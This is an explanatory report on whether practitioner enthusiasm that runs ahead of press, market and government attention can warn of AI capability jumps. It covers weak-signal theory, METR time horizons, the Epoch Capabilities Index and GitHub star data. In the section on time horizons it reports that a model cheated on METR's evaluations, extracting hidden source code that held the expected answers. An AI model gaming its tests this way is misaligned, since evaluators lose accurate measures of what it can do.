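# Practitioner enthusiasm, institutional attention and early warning of AI capability jumps

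## What the signal is and the argument behind it

People who build with AI systems often get excited weeks or months before newspapers, markets, academics and governments take notice. *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), the opening chapter of a self-published online book, describes one example. The American AI company Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model on 24 November 2025, and over the next two months some engineering teams reorganised their work around tools like it. Investors did not sell software companies' shares heavily until the first week of February 2026, about ten weeks after the release.

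A gap signal occurs when practitioner enthusiasm is high relative to institutional attention, with each measured against its own past. Practitioners are people who build with AI systems or experiment closely on them, for pay or as a hobby. Observers can gauge their enthusiasm from downloads, posts, usage figures and the stars that programmers award to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Institutional attention is how much notice the press, financial markets, academic research, legislatures and government agencies take. Measures such as newspaper articles and GitHub stars have no common unit, so they can't be compared directly, but an observer can check whether each count is unusual compared with its own past.

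The proposal is that such a gap can warn of a capability jump, meaning a gain in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than the previous trend predicts for the time elapsed. The warning might come before the jump itself, before anyone has measured the jump, or only before the wider public hears about it. Someone who wants time to prepare for a new ability needs to know which of these warnings the gap provides.

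### Some vocabulary

A language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. Those patterns are stored in billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. With a closed model, users can only send requests to the company's computers.

An agent framework is software that lets a language model take a series of actions with tools, not just answer. If a programmer asks a model on its own to fix a bug, it replies with suggested code. Inside an agent framework, the same model can open the files, change them, run the tests, read the error message and try again. A new framework can therefore change what people can do with a model released months earlier.

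Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompts, tools or further training. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Both make it harder to say when a model gained an ability, since it may have had the ability for some time before anyone found a way to bring it out.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. SWE-bench Pro, for instance, tests software engineering. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarises the doubts of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR. Benchmark tasks are clean and self-contained while real work is messy, so scores tend to overstate what a model can do in a job. Researchers also replace the tests once models reach the highest scores, which makes benchmarks a poor measure of progress over several years.

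### Five dates

Any claim that one thing came before another needs dates. For a given ability, five matter:

1. The ability exists inside a company.
2. The public gets access to it.
3. Practitioner enthusiasm bursts.
4. The press or the markets react.
5. Governments act, for example with a law, a rule or an inquiry.

Lead time is the interval between a signal and the event it is meant to precede, so it depends on which event is chosen. In the Claude Opus 4.5 case, the market reacted ten weeks after the public got access to the model. Enthusiasm must have preceded the market's reaction by less than that, because engineers needed some of those weeks to find out what the model could do. Enthusiasm did not precede the ability itself, since Anthropic had the model before any outsider could praise it.

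The date an ability first exists is usually the hardest to establish. Cotra notes that companies decide when to announce their scores, and typically do so when they release a model. She points to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading company sells products only slightly better than its rivals' and keeps its most capable models secret. She proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.

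The five events need not happen in the order listed. The press can write at length about a system that no outsider has used. This produces a reverse gap, in which institutional attention is high before practitioners have access.

### Four premises

The argument for reading the gap as a warning seems to need four premises:

1. Practitioners meet new abilities before institutions do.
2. Their enthusiasm follows real ability.
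3. Institutions react later.
4. The signal adds something that benchmarks and forecasters do not already show.

In the first premise, meeting an ability means using it for serious work, not just having access to it. A reporter or a civil servant can open an account on the day of a release, just as a programmer can, but the programmer has a backlog of hard work to try the model on and remembers where the last one failed. The premise is true if practitioners put a new ability to serious work earlier than the people who inform institutions do. It is false for any ability that a company does not release.

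For enthusiasm to follow ability, it has to rise when ability jumps and stay roughly level otherwise. A burst of enthusiasm is evidence of a jump to the extent that P(burst | jump) is larger than P(burst | no jump). If practitioners got excited about every release, they would never miss a jump, but their excitement would be worthless as evidence. Price cuts, marketing and novelty could all raise P(burst | no jump). Crossing a reliability threshold, the point at which a task that usually failed starts to succeed often enough for daily use, could do the same. A model can cross such a threshold after only a small improvement, giving practitioners good reason to be excited without any jump in the underlying capability.

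The claim that institutions react later has to specify which institution and how much later. Share prices can move within hours and a legislature may take years, so an average delay across the two would describe neither. The delay also has to be long enough for someone to act on the signal. Finally, practitioners' enthusiasm can't be a result of the institutional attention it is meant to predict. If a newspaper article leads thousands of people to try a tool, their enthusiasm gives no advance notice of that attention.

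The fourth premise is the most demanding. It holds that learning about the gap would improve the estimate of an analyst who already knows the latest benchmark scores and expert forecasts. Those forecasts include the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) where AI will be in six months, one year and five years. The questions go beyond test scores and include, for example, whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. Cotra would also like to see measured productivity, including the share of code changes inside AI companies that AI systems both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. If the gap signal adds anything, it is perhaps information about the messy, open-ended work that practitioners do all day and benchmarks measure poorly.

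### Weak signals, lead users and horizon scanning

In business strategy, the idea that faint early signs deserve attention grew out of the oil embargo of the 1970s. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, started from the fact that most of the firms surprised by the oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. Observers had blamed the lack of such systems for a run of corporate crises that began in the 1950s.

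Ansoff graded a signal by how much the manager who receives it knows. *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, by Mankelwicz and Kitahara, describes his five levels. At the lowest, the manager only senses a threat or an opportunity. At each higher level the manager learns one more thing, in this order: its source, the size and timing of its effects, the possible responses, and the likely outcome. A weak signal belongs to the bottom two levels. Ansoff wanted managers to start gathering information at that stage. As Mankelwicz and Kitahara read him, he thought managers more often failed by searching too little and too late than by missing the signals.

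According to *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021), the early theorists hoped to prevent surprise through wider awareness of emerging developments and did not expect better predictions. That is a more modest claim than the one about AI enthusiasm. The concept was also loosely defined. Van Veen and Ortt found 68 descriptions of weak signals in the literature, and the most popular appeared only five times. They propose defining weakness as distance from the observer's frame of reference. Their example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who saw the iPhone launch in 2007 and judged it too expensive because he did not know the subscription model that would spread its cost. On that definition, the same AI release could be a strong signal to a programmer and noise to a minister, which is roughly the assumption behind the gap signal.

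Ansoff's theory also had little evidence behind it. Uskali (2005), in *Paying Attention to Weak Signals*, remarks that Ansoff presented no research results for it, and that signals of change are easier to identify once the change has happened. Uskali's own study covered 87 stories from one day's issue of the Finnish business newspaper *Kauppalehti*. He marked 32 weak signals in 28 of them, and found the weaker ones mostly near the end of a story. The sample is small and the marking rested on his judgement as a journalist, but the study suggests that counting headlines would miss the press's earliest mentions of a change.

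Eric von Hippel, an innovation researcher at MIT, shifted attention from signs to people. In *Lead Users*, von Hippel (1986) argued that in fast-moving fields most customers lack the experience to say what they will need. Lead users already have strong needs that will become general in the market months or years later, so they can serve as a "need-forecasting laboratory". They must also stand to gain significantly from a solution, a condition von Hippel (1988) restates in *Predicting the Source of Innovation*. The expected gain gives them a reason to build one themselves.

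The 1988 account also describes a first test, which von Hippel ran with Glen Urban on software for designing printed circuit boards. They chose a trend, the growing density of circuits on a board, and then surveyed 136 users. A statistical grouping divided the users into 38 lead users and 98 others. Of the lead users, 87% had built their own design system, against 1% of the others. Building one's own system was also the best marker of which group a respondent fell into, so the next result is better evidence. Experts from five lead-user firms designed an improved system, and 78.6% of respondents in a follow-up survey ranked it first, ahead of their current system and the best one on sale.

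AI practitioners resemble lead users in that they encounter future conditions early. But von Hippel's subjects were forecasting what other people would want, while a capability jump is a change in what machines can do. He also had to choose a trend before he could identify who was ahead of it, and a jump is by definition a departure from trend. He cautioned that early adopters generally differ from later ones, although the two groups had very similar preferences in this test.

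Governments routinely look for early signs, a practice known as horizon scanning. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* follows a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day in defining it as a systematic examination of information to identify threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the parliamentary term. That means looking years ahead, whereas the period at issue with AI releases is weeks or months. In *Models of Horizon Scanning*, a study for the European Commission, Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues (2015) explicitly link scanning to early warning and describe it as a way to "gain" lead time. They chose cases with a reputation for success, a bias they acknowledge, so their study cannot show how often scanning fails.

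Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for things nobody has noticed, from issue-centred scanning, which monitors something already identified. They suggest that the first trace of a problem may be as slight as a tweet about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face. Conservation scientists vet such items in an annual exercise rather than passing them straight to governments. About 25 experts each submit two to five issues and score them anonymously. They then investigate issues outside their own specialisms, meet to discuss them and score again, leaving 15 issues. Raw counts of downloads or stars go through no comparable filter. Even well-filtered findings may not be acted on, and Wintle and colleagues think this risk may be higher when no decision-maker asked for the scan.

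### Matt Shumer's essay

The best-known recent statement of the idea is an essay by Matt Shumer, co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing tool. "Something Big Is Happening" appeared online on 9 or 10 February 2026, and *Fortune* ran a shortened version on 11 February. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asks readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling looked eccentric. He writes that everything changed within about three weeks. He says AI is in the same "this seems overblown" phase, and that the gap between public perception and reality is enormous and dangerous.

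His evidence comes from his own work. He says he now describes an app in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and returns to finished work. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding and correcting the model. He attributes the public's doubts to most people using free versions, which he estimates are more than a year behind the paid ones. This is an argument for the premise that practitioners encounter new abilities first.

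However, Shumer does not claim to have foreseen a jump. He writes that technology workers are "not making predictions" but reporting what has already happened in their own jobs and telling other professions that they are next. So the event he warns of is the spread of an existing ability to law, finance, medicine and other office work. He was also not ahead of the markets, since his essay mentions a $1 trillion fall in the value of software companies earlier that month.

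*Something Big Is Happening*, the book chapter that borrows his title, calls the delay the "Confirmation Gap", the interval between a technology crossing a threshold of practical capability and the broader public recognising it. This is close to the gap signal but not interchangeable with it, because the Confirmation Gap can be measured only after the public has caught on, and it assumes that a threshold was crossed. A warning has to be readable before then, when nobody can be sure that the practitioners are right.

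The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focused on that uncertainty. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that it stumbles on reliability and offers no data for its claims about what the latest systems can do. The essay's longer version cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can handle has been doubling every few months. Marcus's answer, quoted in the blog post *Something big is being sold*, is that the measure uses a 50% success criterion and that the tasks are about coding. He is challenging the premise that enthusiasm follows real ability. One founder's good Monday could reflect a large jump, a small improvement that happened to suit his work, or a run of luck. Shumer also has a commercial interest in the technology he praises. Controlled trials had not settled the matter. Mogensen and Stockton report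 that METR's first trial, in 2025, found that AI slowed experienced developers down, while a later one suggested the opposite but had methodological problems.

Other critics accepted more of the premise but attacked the conclusion. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing...*, grant that AI completes long, complex tasks at record speed but call the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, rejects the comparison with COVID. He argues that the virus spread quickly and biologically, regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement cycles and liability rules. If he is right, practitioners could be correct about a new ability and still be a poor guide to when its effects will arrive elsewhere.

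## What counts as a capability jump and how it is dated

A practitioner who says that AI has suddenly got better could be describing any of several events. Shumer reported that he could leave a model alone for four hours and return to finished work. The model may have improved enormously, it may have improved slightly but just enough to finish the work alone, or he may have found a better way to run it. Each of these events has its own date, and not all of them are capability jumps.

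### Four events that people call jumps

A capability jump is a break in a measured trend. The break can be a step, where one model scores well above the trend line, or a steeper slope, where later models improve faster than earlier ones did. Either can happen without the other. For example, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, but saw no very large jumps.

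A model can cross a reliability threshold without any break in the trend. If a job has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). At 97% per step, it finishes about 54% of the time. The modest gain per step may be exactly on trend, but the model now finishes the job more often than it fails.

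Lower costs or wider access bring an existing ability to more people without improving the best available model. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, AI at a constant level of performance has become cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

Better elicitation gets more out of an existing model. Jailbreak users do this, and so do evaluators, who try a model in several frameworks before testing it properly.

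In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of the history of technology, the research group AI Impacts measured the size of a step change in years of past progress, by dividing the gain by the previous yearly rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and a new machine raised it by 20, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts found ten events worth more than a hundred years of earlier progress on some metric, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 others that were smaller or less robust. It chose many of its cases because someone suspected a discontinuity, so the counts don't show how often technologies jump. The calculation also needs a scale on which earlier progress was steady, which a single AI benchmark rarely provides for long.

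### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this problem. Models released years apart have often taken no benchmark in common, or only ones that were hopeless for the older model or trivial for the newer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index, which joins many benchmarks into one scale. They start with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then assume that every score follows one formula:

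score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at C = 1.60, and GPT-5 on its high setting at C = 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, α(C − D) is 3 × (−0.40) = −1.2 for GPT-4, which gives a score of 23%. For GPT-5 it is 3 × 0.65 = 1.95, which gives 88%. On an easier benchmark with D = 0 and the same slope, both models would score above 99%, and their scores would be too close to distinguish them.

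Only the scores are known, so a computer estimates C, D and α from them. It starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every C and D changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero point and the size of a unit by convention, fixing one benchmark, WinoGrande, at D = 0 and α = 1.

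On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A single step of 0.55 would be a one-year discontinuity in AI Impacts' terms. The public index uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 at around 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That was above what the trend for reasoning models would have predicted before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (A reasoning model is one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers.)

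### Testing for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tried to detect changes in slope. They fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the leading models, using a computer to choose the breakpoint, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. They counted a ratio above a threshold, here 2, as an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues first ran the test on simulated data in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the test detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. On simulated data with no acceleration, the test raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of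 the record. If one period in five held a real acceleration and the test detected every one, about three alarms in five would be false. They recommend the test only as a prompt for further investigation.

On the real record, the test found a breakpoint around April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold. METR's data on task length also show a possible acceleration in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures draw on many of the same models and favour tasks that a computer can mark.

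A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), supports the acceleration but not the exact date. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off step and then a trend two to three times as steep. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, about five months after the breakpoint in the ECI data. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so it remains unclear whether capabilities jumped in a step or sped up gradually. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a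 year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on mathematics and programming.

### Time horizons

METR expresses capability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time human experts typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it is a measure of difficulty and does not tell anyone how long an AI can work alone. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve:

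P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the ECI formula with log h as capability and log t as difficulty, except that the difficulties come from timing people on the tasks. If β is 1 and h is four hours, the model succeeds on half of four-hour tasks and on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

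Success rates vary a lot around the average, even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Two practitioners with equally long tasks could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether GPT-5 had crossed a reliability threshold for their work.

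Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard it is to measure the size of a step. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, against about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. That increase is 1.26 doublings, which equals nearly nine months of progress at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, or five months at the faster rate of one every four months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Measured from five hours at the long-run rate, the step could be equal to less than three weeks of progress or more than two years.

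The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough, and had to estimate how long many of the longest ones would take a human. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same framework. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs that involved cheating.

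METR responded with a broader set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities still grew exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work has no automatic marking, so every measurement takes expert time, and the experts may disagree.

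### Disputes over the scales

There is no agreed unit of AI capability, so the size of a jump depends on the scale used. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose by about seven hours, which is more than all previous progress combined but only a little over one doubling. Ho and colleagues found that ECI scores closely track the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), with each doubling corresponding to about 0.19 of their units. Steady progress on the ECI therefore appears as exponential growth when the time horizon is plotted in hours. These comparisons don't show which scale matches usefulness.

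Each doubling of a model's time horizon may not represent the same gain in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model would seem to jump as it moved through the 2-to-30-minute range, because a small improvement in ability would lengthen its horizon a lot.

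Trends in time horizons are more robust than individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis also did not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

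The ECI has similar weak points. Its S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100%, so a perfect benchmark score doesn't correspond to any finite capability, and somebody has to decide how to handle it. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the results still depend on how perfect scores are handled. A single number also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra topped the overall index with 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

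People can also disagree about the shape of a change when they have the same data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a graph of Anthropic's models on an internal version of the ECI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the finding as progress about twice as fast since October 2025, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph as a step when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and thought this matched the data quite well. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders have little evidence to settle the question.

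The baseline is also in dispute. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. Their curve for 15 leading models reached its inflection point, where growth starts to slow and the curve is halfway to its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. Since GPT-5's time horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes two months later, the implied ceiling was roughly four and a half hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5 and the whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6 were above that, so the simple S-curve has failed.

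Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which basic ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve and are multiplied together. It put the slowdown in reasoning at June 2026, but the ECI record that November shows no sign of one. They did not offer either curve as a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their model makes jumps harder to count, because a run of separate breakthroughs could add up to a smooth exponential. Each breakthrough would then be a jump relative to the technology before it but not relative to the overall trend.

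In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam challenged the link between benchmarks and work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared 80% time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). The comparison for the same models is fairer, since the best model may have belonged to another company.

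A constant gap of this kind would not affect the date of a jump, because it would shrink every model's horizon by the same factor. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, a break on the benchmarks might correspond to little change at work. However, impossible tasks can badly distort an 80% measure, because no model could reach 80% if more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible. Naam lists such tasks among the objections he has received. Epoch AI's own trial gives him some support on the level of ability, if not on its growth. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

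### Which jumps have usable dates

A warning that comes weeks ahead can be tested only against an event whose date is known to within weeks. Changes in the rate of progress cannot be dated that precisely. The 2024 acceleration is among the best documented, but the two ways of dating it give dates about five months apart.

Steps do better, because a new model has an exact release date. The first independent measurement usually has one too. Combining the update log on METR's page with release dates, most of which come from Ge and colleagues, gives these delays:

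| Model | Public release | Added to METR's page | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | none |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | none |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |

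The three models with no delay all came from OpenAI, probably because METR had access to them before release. For the others, practitioners had 11 to 39 days to show enthusiasm before METR published its measurement. METR says an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models. Enthusiasm could more easily come before a result from the ECI acceleration test, which needs two to three months even in favourable simulations.

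A capability jump is sometimes measured before outside users can try the model. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It recorded that judgement on 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model, and published it on the day of the release, 9 November.

Price cuts, wider access and new elicitation methods also have exact public dates. They are useful for comparison, because a burst of enthusiasm that follows only a price cut is a false alarm. The date of an elicitation method, though, shows only that the ability existed by then, and it may have existed earlier. A reliability threshold has a usable date only if someone fixes the tasks and the required success rate in advance, then tests every new model on those tasks. Taking the date from practitioners' accounts would be circular, because their enthusiasm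 would count as both the warning and the event.

Steps at release are therefore the best remaining test of whether the gap signal gives early warning of a capability jump, provided the required size is also fixed in advance. One reasonable rule would require a single step to equal at least six months of progress at the earlier pace, with a confidence interval that excludes the trend. Opus 4.6 would not count under that rule, because the bottom of its interval was barely above Opus 4.5.

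## Measuring practitioner enthusiasm

Testing the gap signal against model releases also requires a dated record of practitioners' enthusiasm. Several such records exist, and they differ in how much people give up to produce them. Starring a project on GitHub takes one click, while a developer who turns down paid work because it excludes AI loses money. Measures that require more sacrifice are generally harder to fake but tend to change more slowly.

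| Measure | Cost to the practitioner | What it records | How fast it moves | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and likes | A click | Approval, or a bookmark | Hours | Fake stars, launch timing |
| Posts | Minutes of writing | Stated opinion | Hours | Self-promotion, misread tone |
| Downloads | Setup time and disk space | An intention to try something | Days | Automated downloads, new installers |
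| Tokens bought | Money, often an employer's | Amount of use | Days to weeks | Price changes, agents that use more tokens per task |
| Share of code commits | Work published under one's own name | Use that produced something | Weeks | Missing or changed labels |
| Refusal to work without the tool | Lost pay | Reliance | Months | Pay rates, habit, mistaken beliefs |

### Stars and likes

GitHub users star a project because they like it or because they want to find it again, and the count doesn't separate the two. Other stars are bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched about 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 and flagged 6.0 million as suspected fakes.

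Their software looked for two patterns. The first was an account that starred a single repository (the place where a project keeps its files), did at most one other thing there on the same day, and then did nothing more. This pattern accounted for 1.06 million stars. The second, which accounted for the other 4.93 million, was a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers promise delivery by a certain date, so the accounts they control tend to act together.

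Both patterns catch some innocent users, so He and colleagues kept only repositories with a clear spike in suspected fake stars. In at least one month, a repository had to receive more than 50 suspected fakes, and more of these than other stars. Fakes also had to make up over 10% of its all-time total. That left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars. The first search, in July 2024, covered the previous five years, and a later update extended it to December. Campaigns surged during 2024 and peaked in July, when they involved 16.66% of repositories that gained at least 50 stars.

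By January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that the method mostly found real abuse. But judging by their names, most of the deleted repositories were malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, so the 16.66% figure probably overstates the problem for well-known AI projects. Among the surviving repositories that He and colleagues classified, AI was still the largest category after spam and malware, at 16.6%. AI projects also made up 25 of the 78 flagged repositories that reached GitHub's Trending page.

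Fake stars attract a few real ones, but only briefly. A 1% rise in a repository's fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and fewer after that. A 1% rise in real stars was followed by 0.36% more real stars the next month. The small boost from fake stars comes within two months, roughly the period over which the gap signal is supposed to give warning.

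### Posts

A post can include details that a star can't, such as what somebody tried and where the model failed. Members of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models themselves, write many such posts. But the person posting may have something to promote. In *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*, Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues (2025) collected 2,195 links to AI projects on GitHub that people had submitted to Hacker News, a site where programmers share and vote on links. At least 19% of the links came from someone who had contributed to the project.

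Tone is also hard to measure at scale. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues had two people label a sample of stories and comments as positive, negative or neutral, then tested four language models against those labels. The best score was about 0.76 out of 1 for both stories and comments. Most stories were neutral announcements, and positive comments outnumbered negative ones throughout the two years.

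One study of how exposure on Hacker News affects projects compared 163 projects, all at least six months old, in the month before and the month after they were submitted. Stars, forks (copies that other programmers make to modify) and new contributors all rose significantly. The study had no comparison group of similar projects that nobody had submitted. If developers tend to submit a project when they release a new version, the release could account for some of the rise.

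Kraishan (2025), in *Launch-Day Diffusion*, measured how quickly AI tools gained stars after a Hacker News post, using 138 launches. Star counts were flat before the post. On average, projects then gained 121 stars in 24 hours, 189 in 48 hours and 289 in a week. The medians were much lower because a few launches went viral. Projects posted between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC gained about 200 more stars than those posted at poor times. That comparison doesn't account for differences between projects, such as whether more experienced developers may choose better hours. Even so, a difference this large could obscure any link between stars and a tool's quality.

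These results also mean that posts and stars are not independent evidence. One popular post can raise both counts at about the same time, so adding them together will count the same burst of interest twice.

Practitioners' stated opinion of a tool can worsen even when most of them use it. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, favourable views of AI tools fell from 70% to 60% in the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Two-thirds of respondents complained of answers that were "almost right but not quite". *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) cites the same survey as showing that 84% of programmers used AI. Widespread use gives more people a chance to run into a tool's faults, so a drop in approval need not mean that the tool has got worse.

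### Downloads and tokens

Downloading a model takes more effort than liking it, but most models get neither downloads nor likes. In *The AI Community Building the Future?*, Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, using data from October 2023. About 71% had no downloads and 91% had no likes. The top 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads. The average model had 1.14 likes, while the most liked had more than 9,000.

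With activity this concentrated, a site-wide average would be a poor measure of enthusiasm for a new model, and a total would mostly reflect a few popular models, some of them old. Osborne and colleagues also counted how many of the site's web applications used each model. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was still among the top three, with 1,002 applications. An observer looking for a burst of enthusiasm would do better to track how quickly each new model climbs into the top 1%.

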